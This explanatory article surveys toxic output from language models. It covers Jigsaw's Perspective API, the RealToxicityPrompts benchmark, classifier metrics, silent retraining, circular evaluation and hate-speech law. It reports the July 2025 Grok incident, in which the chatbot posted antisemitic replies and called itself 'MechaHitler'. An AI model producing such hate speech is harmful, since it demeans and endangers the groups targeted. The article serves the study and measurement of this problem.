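# Toxic output from language models: definitions, hate-speech classifiers and the disclosure of sensitive information

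## What toxic output is and the terms used to measure it

Toxic output is text from a language model that is hateful, abusive, profane or obscene. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models. IBM lists toxic output in its public catalogue of AI risks, the AI risk atlas, and counts bullying as toxic. Other organisations define toxic output differently. A definition may exclude mere swearing or include politely worded advice on self-harm, so a figure for how toxic a model is means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

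### Why language models produce abusive text

Models learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of the web is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, through Perspective API, a free Google service that scores a text's toxicity between 0 and 1. About 4.3% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. The team also found good evidence that training data shapes what a raw model writes. When GPT-2 wrote 25 short passages with no prompt, it had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic passage. Further training on toxic web documents raised that chance to 93%, and further training on non-toxic ones lowered it to 9%.

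Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that training on some toxic text can make a finished model less toxic, even though it makes the raw model more so. They trained a small model from scratch several times on the same clean text, adding increasing amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, up to a quarter of the mix. The raw models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose. The team then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction that corresponds to toxicity. After strong steering, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan were less toxic than the one trained on none. They attribute this to exposure giving a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to suppress. Cleaning the data can also work. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method for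 rewriting the toxic passages in a training corpus, and reports that the probability of toxic output fell from 0.42 to 0.18 in GPT2-XL, by now a very old model.

The prompt also affects toxicity, because a model continues the text it is given. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first halves of web sentences and collected 25 continuations of each. Toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, and harmless openings did so half the time. Chatbots now receive a good deal of training against this, but the user's tone and the model's are still linked. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. For all five, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect match in order). The data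 include only conversations that people chose to publish, and the topic may explain part of the correlation, because a request to translate an insult raises the toxicity scores of both the question and the answer.

Experiments that vary the prompt come closer to showing a cause. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated users of a social network. Their output was mostly civil until the prompt included posts by the person they were imitating, and then it became toxic where those posts were toxic. Something similar happened in public in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement from the Grok account, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison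 (2025), the company blamed a few lines in the chatbot's standing instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which the company said reinforced hate speech already in the thread. This is the company's own diagnosis, though it says it reached it by experimenting with the instructions.

Instructions can also limit toxic output. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that when a chatbot was told to stay respectful, all its replies to both hostile and civil messages scored below 0.30 on Perspective. A model wrote the hostile messages after being instructed to use offensive partisan language, and users can give the same kind of instruction. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but doesn't remove them, so a determined user or an accident of later training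 can reactivate them.

### Frameworks, classifiers and benchmarks

The word "toxic" is used in three activities, and much confusion comes from applying a result from one to another.

Risk frameworks, such as IBM's atlas, list and define the ways AI can do harm so that companies and public bodies know what to look for. Each entry is a written description and need not include a test for whether a given sentence falls under it.

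A classifier takes a text and returns a label or a score. Perspective was built for comments that people post on websites. Newer safety classifiers, such as Google's ShieldGemma, check a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply against a written policy.

RealToxicityPrompts is a typical benchmark for measuring how toxic a model's output is. The model under test writes 25 continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings. The benchmark then reports the average score of the worst continuation for each opening and the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. Perspective scores the continuations and no person reads them, so Perspective's errors carry over into the results. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgements and agreed with it on 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2 and 88% of passages written by people.

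One tool can serve several of these purposes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which Google will shut down at the end of 2026. Of these papers, 61 used it to help evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. They argue that when developers filter with a classifier and then evaluate the resulting model with the same classifier, the test cannot detect the classifier's mistakes, including the absence of text that it wrongly removed from the training data.

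### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure things that people define differently, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply social scientists' method to AI. It starts from a concept, the loose set of meanings that a word like "toxic" has in ordinary use. The researcher narrows the concept to a construct, an explicit definition tied to observable features of a text. (Wallach and colleagues call this the "systematized concept"; Hartmann and colleagues use the shorter word.) The researcher then puts the construct into practice with an instrument, such as a classifier, a set of guidelines for human annotators, or a rule for adding up scores. Applying the instrument to a sample of texts produces measurements.

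Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. The concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". They narrow it to a construct by choosing some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and some patterns of language known from research, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The quantity to measure is how many times these patterns occur. The instrument requires someone to count them, and it matters whether that person is a sociolinguist, a member of the group or a crowdworker paid by the task. The annotators also need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find the ambiguities.

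People can disagree at each step, and the remedies differ. A critic may object that the list of patterns omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". This is a disagreement about the construct, which better annotators will not resolve. Another critic may accept the definition but find a fault in the instrument, such as a software bug that drops one pattern from the total. The choice of texts also matters, because a model's replies to ordinary customers and its replies to people trying to provoke it can give very different totals under the same definition and classifier.

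Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a concept to an instrument for measuring it. When two instruments then disagree, it is hard to say why. Yan and colleagues ran two classifiers over their shared conversations, the open-source model Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify classed 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's as toxic, while OpenAI's service classed 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's as toxic. Claude's figures are uncertain because its sample was small, at 946 conversations. The two tools also use different categories and cut-offs, and the percentages alone don't show whether the gap comes from what each tool is designed to detect or from how well it detects it.

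### Seven example texts

Definitions of toxicity agree on the crudest abuse and part company on less obvious cases. Seven texts, each of them imagined as the reply of a chatbot, cover most of the ground:

- A: a friendly remark with a swear word in it.
- B: a courteous sentence that calls an ethnic group less intelligent than others.
- C: an insult to the user that mentions no identity.
- D: a gentle, sympathetic reply that encourages the user to self-harm.
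- E: a neutral sentence that gives a private person's home address, taken from a customer file.
- F: a threat against that person which includes the address.
- G: a sentence that quotes a slur in order to condemn it.

A uses abusive words but is not hostile, while B expresses hostility without them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries, and all five let through too much indirect hate, which conveys contempt without slurs or open abuse. C is plainly hostile, but it attacks a person rather than a group. D is harmful because of what the user may do next, and E because of who learns the address. F is both a threat and a disclosure of an address.

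G depends on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues included sentences similar to A, C and G in *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite of 3,728 short sentences, hateful and harmless, that they wrote to find out where hate-speech classifiers fail. Three of the four classifiers they tested wrongly marked as hateful more than two thirds of the sentences that quote hate to denounce it. In 2025, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that commercial services still flagged speech against hate. But classifiers shouldn't let all quotation through, because *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that a speaker can also use quotation as cover.

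### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers return a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood of a violation. It does not necessarily measure how bad the text is. To get a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as a violation. Gehman and colleagues set it at 0.5 for Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found that other researchers have used 0.7, often without reporting it. A text that scores 0.6 counts as toxic only under the lower threshold.

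Suppose that a classifier reads 100 texts, of which human annotators have labelled 10 hateful. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 12 texts, and 8 of these are among the 10. The other 4 are false positives, harmless texts that it flagged by mistake; for a hate-speech classifier, G is a likely one. The 2 hateful texts that it missed are false negatives, and B is the sort of text that ends up there. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it, here 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier caught, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

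F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier must do well on both to get a high F1. With a stricter threshold, the same classifier might get the following results.

| Threshold | Flagged | Correct | False positives | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
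| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A classifier that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more hate speech. SiftNinja, the remaining classifier in Röttger and colleagues' test, is an extreme case because it flagged hardly anything. It correctly left unflagged 80% of the sentences that quote hate to denounce it, but it caught only 8% of plain declarations of hatred for a group.

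AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. To calculate it, one plots precision against recall at every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores at random gets roughly the share of violations in the test set, which is 0.10 in the example. In the test set for *ShieldGemma* (2024), about two fifths of the texts break the policy, so random scoring would get around 0.4. The paper reports AU-PRC alongside "optimal F1", which is F1 at the threshold that gives the best result on the test set. A company that uses the classifier with a different threshold should expect a lower F1.

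All these figures measure agreement with the annotators' labels, and so with the concept the annotators had in mind. They also depend on how rare violations are. Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive or toxic, far below the 10% in the example. If the same classifier is applied at the 0.5 threshold to 1,000 texts, of which 10 are hateful, it still catches 8 of them. But at the earlier rate of 4 mistakes per 90 harmless texts, it also flags 44 harmless texts, so its precision drops from 67% to 15%.

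## Toxicity as language that drives people out of a discussion

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate what their readers post. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), the project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse makes people stop expressing themselves or give up on conversations. They also cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed. This concern shaped Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which researchers later applied to language models.

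### The definition and the attributes beside it

Jigsaw defines toxicity in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

A comment has to fit only one of the definition's three adjectives. "Unreasonable" is the broadest and could cover anything from a wild accusation to a bad argument. "Comment" implies a discussion with other people. "Likely" makes the definition a prediction about behaviour. "Someone" leaves open whether the person who leaves is the target, a bystander or an unusually sensitive reader. Other versions of the definition use "you" or "people" instead, and the choice matters because a rater who thinks about "you" considers their own tolerance, while almost any sharp remark would put off "someone".

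A comment is toxic only if it meets both halves of the definition. The friendly remark with a swear word (A) fails the second half because it is unlikely to make anyone leave. The gentle encouragement to self-harm (D) and the neutral sentence with a home address (E) are harmful, but they fail the first half because they are not rude.

Perspective also returns separate scores for several attributes. Most of the definitions below come from the documentation of the *perspective package*, which calls the service from the programming language R. The last column shows which of the seven example texts best fits each definition, though the classifier might not give that text a high score.

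| Attribute | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | Very toxic language; reacts less to friendly swearing | F, the threat |
| Insult | An insulting, inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group | C, the insult to the user |
| Threat | An intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group | F, the threat |
| Identity attack | A negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity | B, the courteous slight on an ethnic group |
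| Profanity | Swear words and other obscene language | A, the friendly remark |

Another attribute covers sexually explicit text. Jigsaw built a second family of attributes from 16 million comments that moderators at *The New York Times* had accepted or rejected. These include "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject", and have more to do with the newspaper's idea of a good comment than with abuse.

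Hartmann and colleagues, in their review of research on Perspective, object that Jigsaw describes each attribute in a single sentence and never explains how the attributes relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. It is therefore unclear whether text that is only profane should count as toxic.

### What the raters were asked

To label the training data, Jigsaw paid crowdworkers to read comments without the surrounding conversation and rate each one on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment. Jigsaw combined their answers into one label, and the data contain no record of anyone leaving a discussion.

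The instructions to raters, which Rieder and Skop quote, describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or keep their views to themselves. The public definition has an implied "and" where the instructions have "or". One could read "otherwise" as a hint that rude comments drive people away in any case, but a rater who follows the wording needs only one of the two conditions. Friendly swearing can then count as toxic because it is rude, and a courteous but graphic description of surgery can count because squeamish readers may leave, though neither meets the public definition.

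Jigsaw used the loose wording for only some of its collections. Its slides show that raters of Civil Comments, another collection, had to consider together whether a comment was rude and whether it was likely to make people leave the discussion. Outsiders can't tell how much each wording influenced the finished classifier, because Jigsaw has not fully documented its training data or its raters.

### What a score between 0 and 1 means

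Jigsaw's documentation explains a toxicity score as the share of people who would perceive a comment as toxic. In a passage quoted on GitHub, the example is a comment that calls the reader an idiot, where a score of 0.8 indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. This matches how Jigsaw prepares its training labels. According to a copy of its guidance in ModsysML's *Google*, a comment that 6 out of 10 raters call toxic is labelled 0.6.

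Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, whereas Jigsaw explains it as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. On their reading, a score of 0.8 means that eight of ten comments with that score are toxic, not that eight of ten readers would find a particular comment toxic. They relied on Jigsaw's calibration of the classifier with isotonic regression, which converts raw outputs into observed frequencies while keeping their order.

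The difficulty is the collection that Jigsaw used for this step. Half of its comments were toxic and half were not, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, and no real website looks like that. If the calibration works as intended, 80% of the comments that score 0.8 are toxic in such an evenly split collection. Elsewhere the share depends on how common toxic comments are. Write s for the score and π for the proportion of toxic comments in the new collection. If the toxic and the harmless comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, the probability that a comment with score s is toxic is

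P = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

Suppose that 3% of comments are toxic, the upper end of the estimate Gehman and colleagues cite for online content. A comment that scores 0.8 then has an 11% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 22% chance. At 0.5 the formula gives 3%, the same as for a comment picked at random, yet many studies have used 0.5 as the threshold.

The score does not measure severity under any of these interpretations. A crude insult can score close to 1 because nearly everyone recognises it. A coded threat that half the readers miss may score much lower, although it is worse.

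In the copy of its guidance at ModsysML, Jigsaw advised social scientists who study harassment to try thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, and anyone filtering training data to use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the risk of bias. In practice, *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found, researchers usually chose a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper also found that a threshold does not carry over from one language to another. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, while their English translations had a median of 0.012.

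### Whether toxic comments make people leave

There is good evidence that toxic posts can hold people's attention. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who removed toxic content from people's social media feeds. These users then spent less time on the platform, saw fewer advertisements and consumed less content. Because the researchers themselves changed the feeds, this is evidence of cause and effect.

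Two observational studies from 2021 had similar results. Rathje and colleagues found that hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and retweets on Twitter. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have larger, wider and deeper reply trees than other conversations. These studies are weaker evidence because a divisive topic can attract both abuse and replies.

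But a thread can grow while the person under attack goes silent. Time spent on a feed measures readers' attention, whereas Jigsaw was concerned about people who stop writing. Some evidence supports that concern, though it comes from volunteer Wikipedia editors, who have different reasons to stay than people scrolling through a feed. Nogara and colleagues describe a study by Smirnov and colleagues of over 57 million comments on six language editions of Wikipedia, which found that toxic comments to these editors could cause a substantial loss of productivity.

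Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same text repels some readers and engages others, so Jigsaw was wrong to treat the effect as a property of the text. This seems right, and it means that a single score per text averages over readers who react differently. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning a classifier to individual readers improved its accuracy by 86% on average.

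### From comment sections to language models

Researchers had practical reasons to adopt Perspective. It appeared as public concern about online abuse was growing, and in the same year Germany passed a law that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The tool was free, returned a single number in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw published more documentation than most commercial providers, and the names of Google and *The New York Times* made the tool more credible. In realistic tests, it detected hate speech better than academic models did, although all of them did poorly. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day.

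Language model researchers used Perspective mainly because they had so much text to score. Gehman and colleagues had at least 80 gigabytes, far too much for people to read. Once well-known benchmarks used Perspective, anyone who wanted comparable figures had a reason to use it too.

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 50 used it to study online discussion and 18 were critiques; the rest used it to evaluate language models or filter their training data. Some researchers applied it to things Jigsaw had not designed it to detect. In one study of tweets from the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgements of political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

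Applying the definition to language models stretched it further. A chatbot usually has one reader, so there is no discussion for other people to leave, and a passage that GPT-2 writes for a benchmark has no reader. The definition then reduces to how rude a crowdworker would find the text if it were a comment. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of its input, so it could miss an abusive sentence at the end of a long answer.

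### How RealToxicityPrompts measures a model

RealToxicityPrompts, the 2020 benchmark by Gehman and colleagues, did the most to establish Perspective as the standard measure of toxicity in language models. The team took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. They selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 scale, because a random sample would have contained very few toxic ones. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which averaged about 12 tokens (words or parts of words). When Perspective scored the prompts on their own, it rated about 22,000 of the 100,000 as toxic.

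Each of the 25 continuations is at most 20 tokens long. They differ because the model picks each token at random from the more likely ones. Repeated sampling matters because a model whose output is usually civil may still occasionally produce abuse, which a user may see.

The benchmark's two summary figures have names and formulas. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of continuation j of prompt i, and let N be the number of prompts. Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the worst continuation:

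EMT = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation:

TP = (1/N) × (number of prompts i for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5)

Here is a small example with three prompts and five continuations each.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Worst | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.30, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.30 | No |
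| 3 | 0.04, 0.91, 0.07, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.91 | Yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.61, and toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Yet only 3 of the 15 continuations behind these figures are toxic, a share of 0.20, and the average score across all 15 is 0.25.

The number of continuations also affects the result. If each continuation has an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, with five continuations and 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%, with 25. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts therefore did not mean that half of its continuations were toxic.

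Gehman and colleagues tested five models, whose toxicity probabilities on harmless prompts ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. Even a model that wrote in the style of Wikipedia reached 0.44. The team also found that banning a list of swear words and slurs lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43. A method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, lowered it to 0.17 but took 14 seconds per passage instead of 0.2.

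These results come from raw text predictors several generations behind today's chatbots, and the prompts were fragments to continue rather than requests to answer. Researchers have since changed parts of the design. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) kept the 25 continuations and both formulas, but took its prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of explicit and implicit statements about social groups, and scored the output with Detoxify. Developers' reports on current chatbots tend instead to give the share of replies that comply with the company's content policy, often as judged by another model.

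### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not keep an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of the updates by sending old texts through the service again.

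Gehman and colleagues had scored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts by September 2020. When the prompts were scored again in February 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper that reports the new scores calls this a fall of 49%, though its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Many of the new scores were plainly better. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with unusual or misspelt obscenities rose sharply. Retraining had corrected mistakes, but scores from different years now came from different versions of the classifier and were not directly comparable.

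The team then examined HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM scored each model's continuations when the model joined and kept that score. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models then in the benchmark. On its main toxicity measure, the share of toxic continuations, 13 models received a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell three places because other models overtook it, although its value stayed at 0.101. The least toxic models hardly moved. The average change in value was small, but many models had such similar values that small changes reordered them.

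Papers on new methods for reducing toxicity had the same problem, because researchers often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method published only a few months before, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% after rescoring. When the team scored all the methods with the same version, UDDIA compared less well with the older ones than its paper had suggested.

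Rescoring only the continuations does not solve the problem either. Benchmarks report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the old labels put thousands of harmless sentences in the toxic group. Harmless prompts tend to get harmless continuations, so the models looked less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too. They advise researchers to publish the model's output and the scoring date, and to rescore everything before comparing methods.

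### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Retraining makes a classifier's scores inconsistent, but even a perfectly stable classifier can mislead if developers use it both to train a model and to evaluate it. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. Google and DeepMind have reported removing text from training data on the basis of Perspective scores, and researchers have used the same scores to label data for training other classifiers and for teaching models to avoid toxic text. They then used Perspective to evaluate the results.

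The classifier's mistakes in either direction can go undetected in this process. Suppose it gives a high score to a harmless sentence in a minority dialect. The filter removes such sentences, the model rarely learns to write them, and the final test records low toxicity. Now suppose it gives a low score to the polite slight against an ethnic group (B). Such sentences stay in the training data, the model learns to produce them, and the test again records low toxicity.

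RealToxicityPrompts has this weakness too. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's scores both to choose the non-toxic documents for GPT-2's further training and to measure the fall from 33% to 9% that followed. Some of that fall is probably real, but the experiment can't show how much, because GPT-2 may also have learned to avoid harmless text that Perspective scores as toxic.

The same problem arises with Detoxify, another classifier. *Detoxification for LLM* generates several rewritings of each toxic passage and picks one partly by its Detoxify score, then reports a fall in that score from 0.42 to 0.18 as its main result. A sample of human judgements on the final output would be a more independent check.

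Nobody knows how much circular evaluation has distorted published results. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers, and that the effect has yet to be measured across the archived scores.

### The closure

Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

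After that date nobody can repeat the rescoring that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend, or run RealToxicityPrompts on a new model with its original classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive holds scores and record identifiers but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those snippets, but it has no scores for new text. The team has also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions to raters.

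Hartmann and colleagues found no existing replacement for Perspective that both keeps its versions fixed and states clearly what it measures. Detoxify covers seven languages, but it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw could with Perspective. Safety classifiers such as ShieldGemma leave the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues would also like a successor to take into account who is speaking and to whom, though this means holding more personal data.

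They did not build or test such a successor and give no estimate of its cost. They also caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published its documentation, some of its data and its own tests for bias, and critics could find fault with Perspective because they had more to examine.

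## Hate speech and how it differs from toxicity

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Toxicity, as Jigsaw defines it, depends instead on how rude a comment is and whether it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers often treat the two as the same. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that set out to measure hate speech but used Perspective's general toxicity score without mentioning the mismatch. Other studies used the identity-attack score and usually acknowledged that it was an imperfect substitute.

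### Definitions in policy and law

The working definition of hate speech in the United Nations' *Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech* (2019) covers any communication that attacks people, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of who they are. It lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, but leaves the list open by adding "other identity factor". The speaker need not intend harm or call for action. The UN wrote this definition to guide its own work, and it has no legal force. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does bind states, but it is narrower. It requires them to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

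European Union criminal law also focuses on incitement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and publicly incites violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. It also covers denying or grossly trivialising genocide in a way likely to incite such hatred. A state may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting, in which case the offence depends partly on the manner of the speech.

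The EU's list omits sexual orientation, gender and disability, though national laws often go further. In 2021, 20 of the 27 member states had criminalised incitement on grounds of sexual orientation and 17 on grounds of gender, according to European Commission figures cited in Alexandersson's *Vill EU centralisera kampen mot näthat?* (2026). In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an open-ended list (*Time to criminalise hate speech and hate crime under EU law*). Governments could not agree on extending EU powers, and in November 2026 the Commission withdrew its plan to make hate speech an EU-level crime. It is now considering a directive on online incitement to violence and hatred, as Alexandersson reports in *EU planerar direktiv mot näthat* (2026).

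The United States has no general hate-speech offence. The Congressional Research Service, in *The First Amendment* (2024), lists incitement, true threats, defamation and obscenity among the kinds of speech that the government may punish for their content, but not hate speech. Speech counts as incitement only if it is aimed at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. It counts as a true threat only if the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Neither rule depends on the victim's identity, so the threat in text F could be a crime whoever its target was.

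The US Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2017, after the government refused to register the name of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that adopted a slur for Asians to reclaim it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Matal v. Tam* that speech demeaning people for their race, religion or a similar trait is hateful, but that the law protects the freedom to express "the thought that we hate". Alito wrote this passage for four justices, and Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four others, agreed on the point, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes in *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms*.

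| Definition | Characteristics | Must it incite? | Must the speaker intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN working definition | Open list | No | No |
| EU Framework Decision | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Yes, to violence or hatred | Yes |
| US rule on incitement | None | Yes, to imminent lawless action | Yes |

The polite sentence that calls an ethnic group less intelligent than others (B) is hate speech under the UN's definition. Under the EU rules, a prosecutor would also have to show that someone intentionally used it in public to incite hatred. In the United States, it is protected speech.

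Intent is hard to apply as a test to a language model's output. The antisemitic posts that Grok published in July 2025 fit the UN's definition of hate speech, which doesn't require intent. A criminal court would have to look for intent in a person, such as the user who asked for the text or someone at the company. A classifier evaluates only the text, so its result can't establish whether anyone broke the law.

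### Abuse without hate, and hate without abuse

The insult to the user (C) is toxic but is not hate speech, because it does not attack the user for a protected characteristic. If the writer replaced "you" with the name of an ethnic group, the sentence would be both toxic and hate speech.

B is hate speech in polite form. Whether it is also toxic depends on how you read Jigsaw's definition. A reader could fairly call the claim disrespectful, and members of the group might well leave a discussion where people make it. But someone who judges comments by their tone may find nothing wrong with B, and it contains few words that a classifier trained mainly on openly abusive comments would score as toxic.

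The friendly remark with a swear word (A) and the sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it (G) belong to neither category, though both contain words that are common in abuse. Reclaimed slurs, such as the one in the Slants' name, also belong to neither when members of a group use them among themselves with affection or defiance. A classifier cannot tell a reclaimed slur from an attack by the word alone, because the difference depends on who is speaking and to whom.

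Some schemes treat hate speech as the severe end of a scale. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses to screen prompts and chatbot replies. Discriminatory statements are level 1 and hate speech is level 2, and any text at level 2 also counts as level 1. The classifier therefore never gives a text a higher probability of hate speech than of discrimination. B might count only as discriminatory under such a scheme, although the UN's definition makes no such distinction.

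### How classifiers learn from labelled posts

To build a hate-speech classifier, researchers usually collect posts from social media, ask several people to label each one and train a program to predict the labels. Because hate speech is rare, a random sample would contain little of it, so they often search for posts that contain slurs. This gives them more examples of hate speech, but most of those examples contain slurs.

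Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) showed in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* that searching for keywords is a poor way to find hate speech. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a public list of hate-speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, or neither. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive language for about three quarters.

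The team then trained a classifier on these labels. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but most of the tweets belonged to the easier "offensive" category. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61. The classifier misclassified nearly a third of the hateful tweets as merely offensive. It was better at recognising racist and homophobic hate than sexist hate, because the annotators had tended to label sexist tweets as offensive rather than hateful.

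Labels from one project often don't suit another. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets. They used fastText, a tool that encodes the meanings of words, to compute an average meaning for each category, then measured how close the categories were. They also ran the datasets through Perspective, whose accuracy varied with the dataset and category. They concluded that most of the datasets were incompatible because researchers used many different definitions for equivalent concepts. Text C, for instance, would be "offensive" to Davidson and colleagues, "toxic" to Jigsaw and "abusive" in some other collections.

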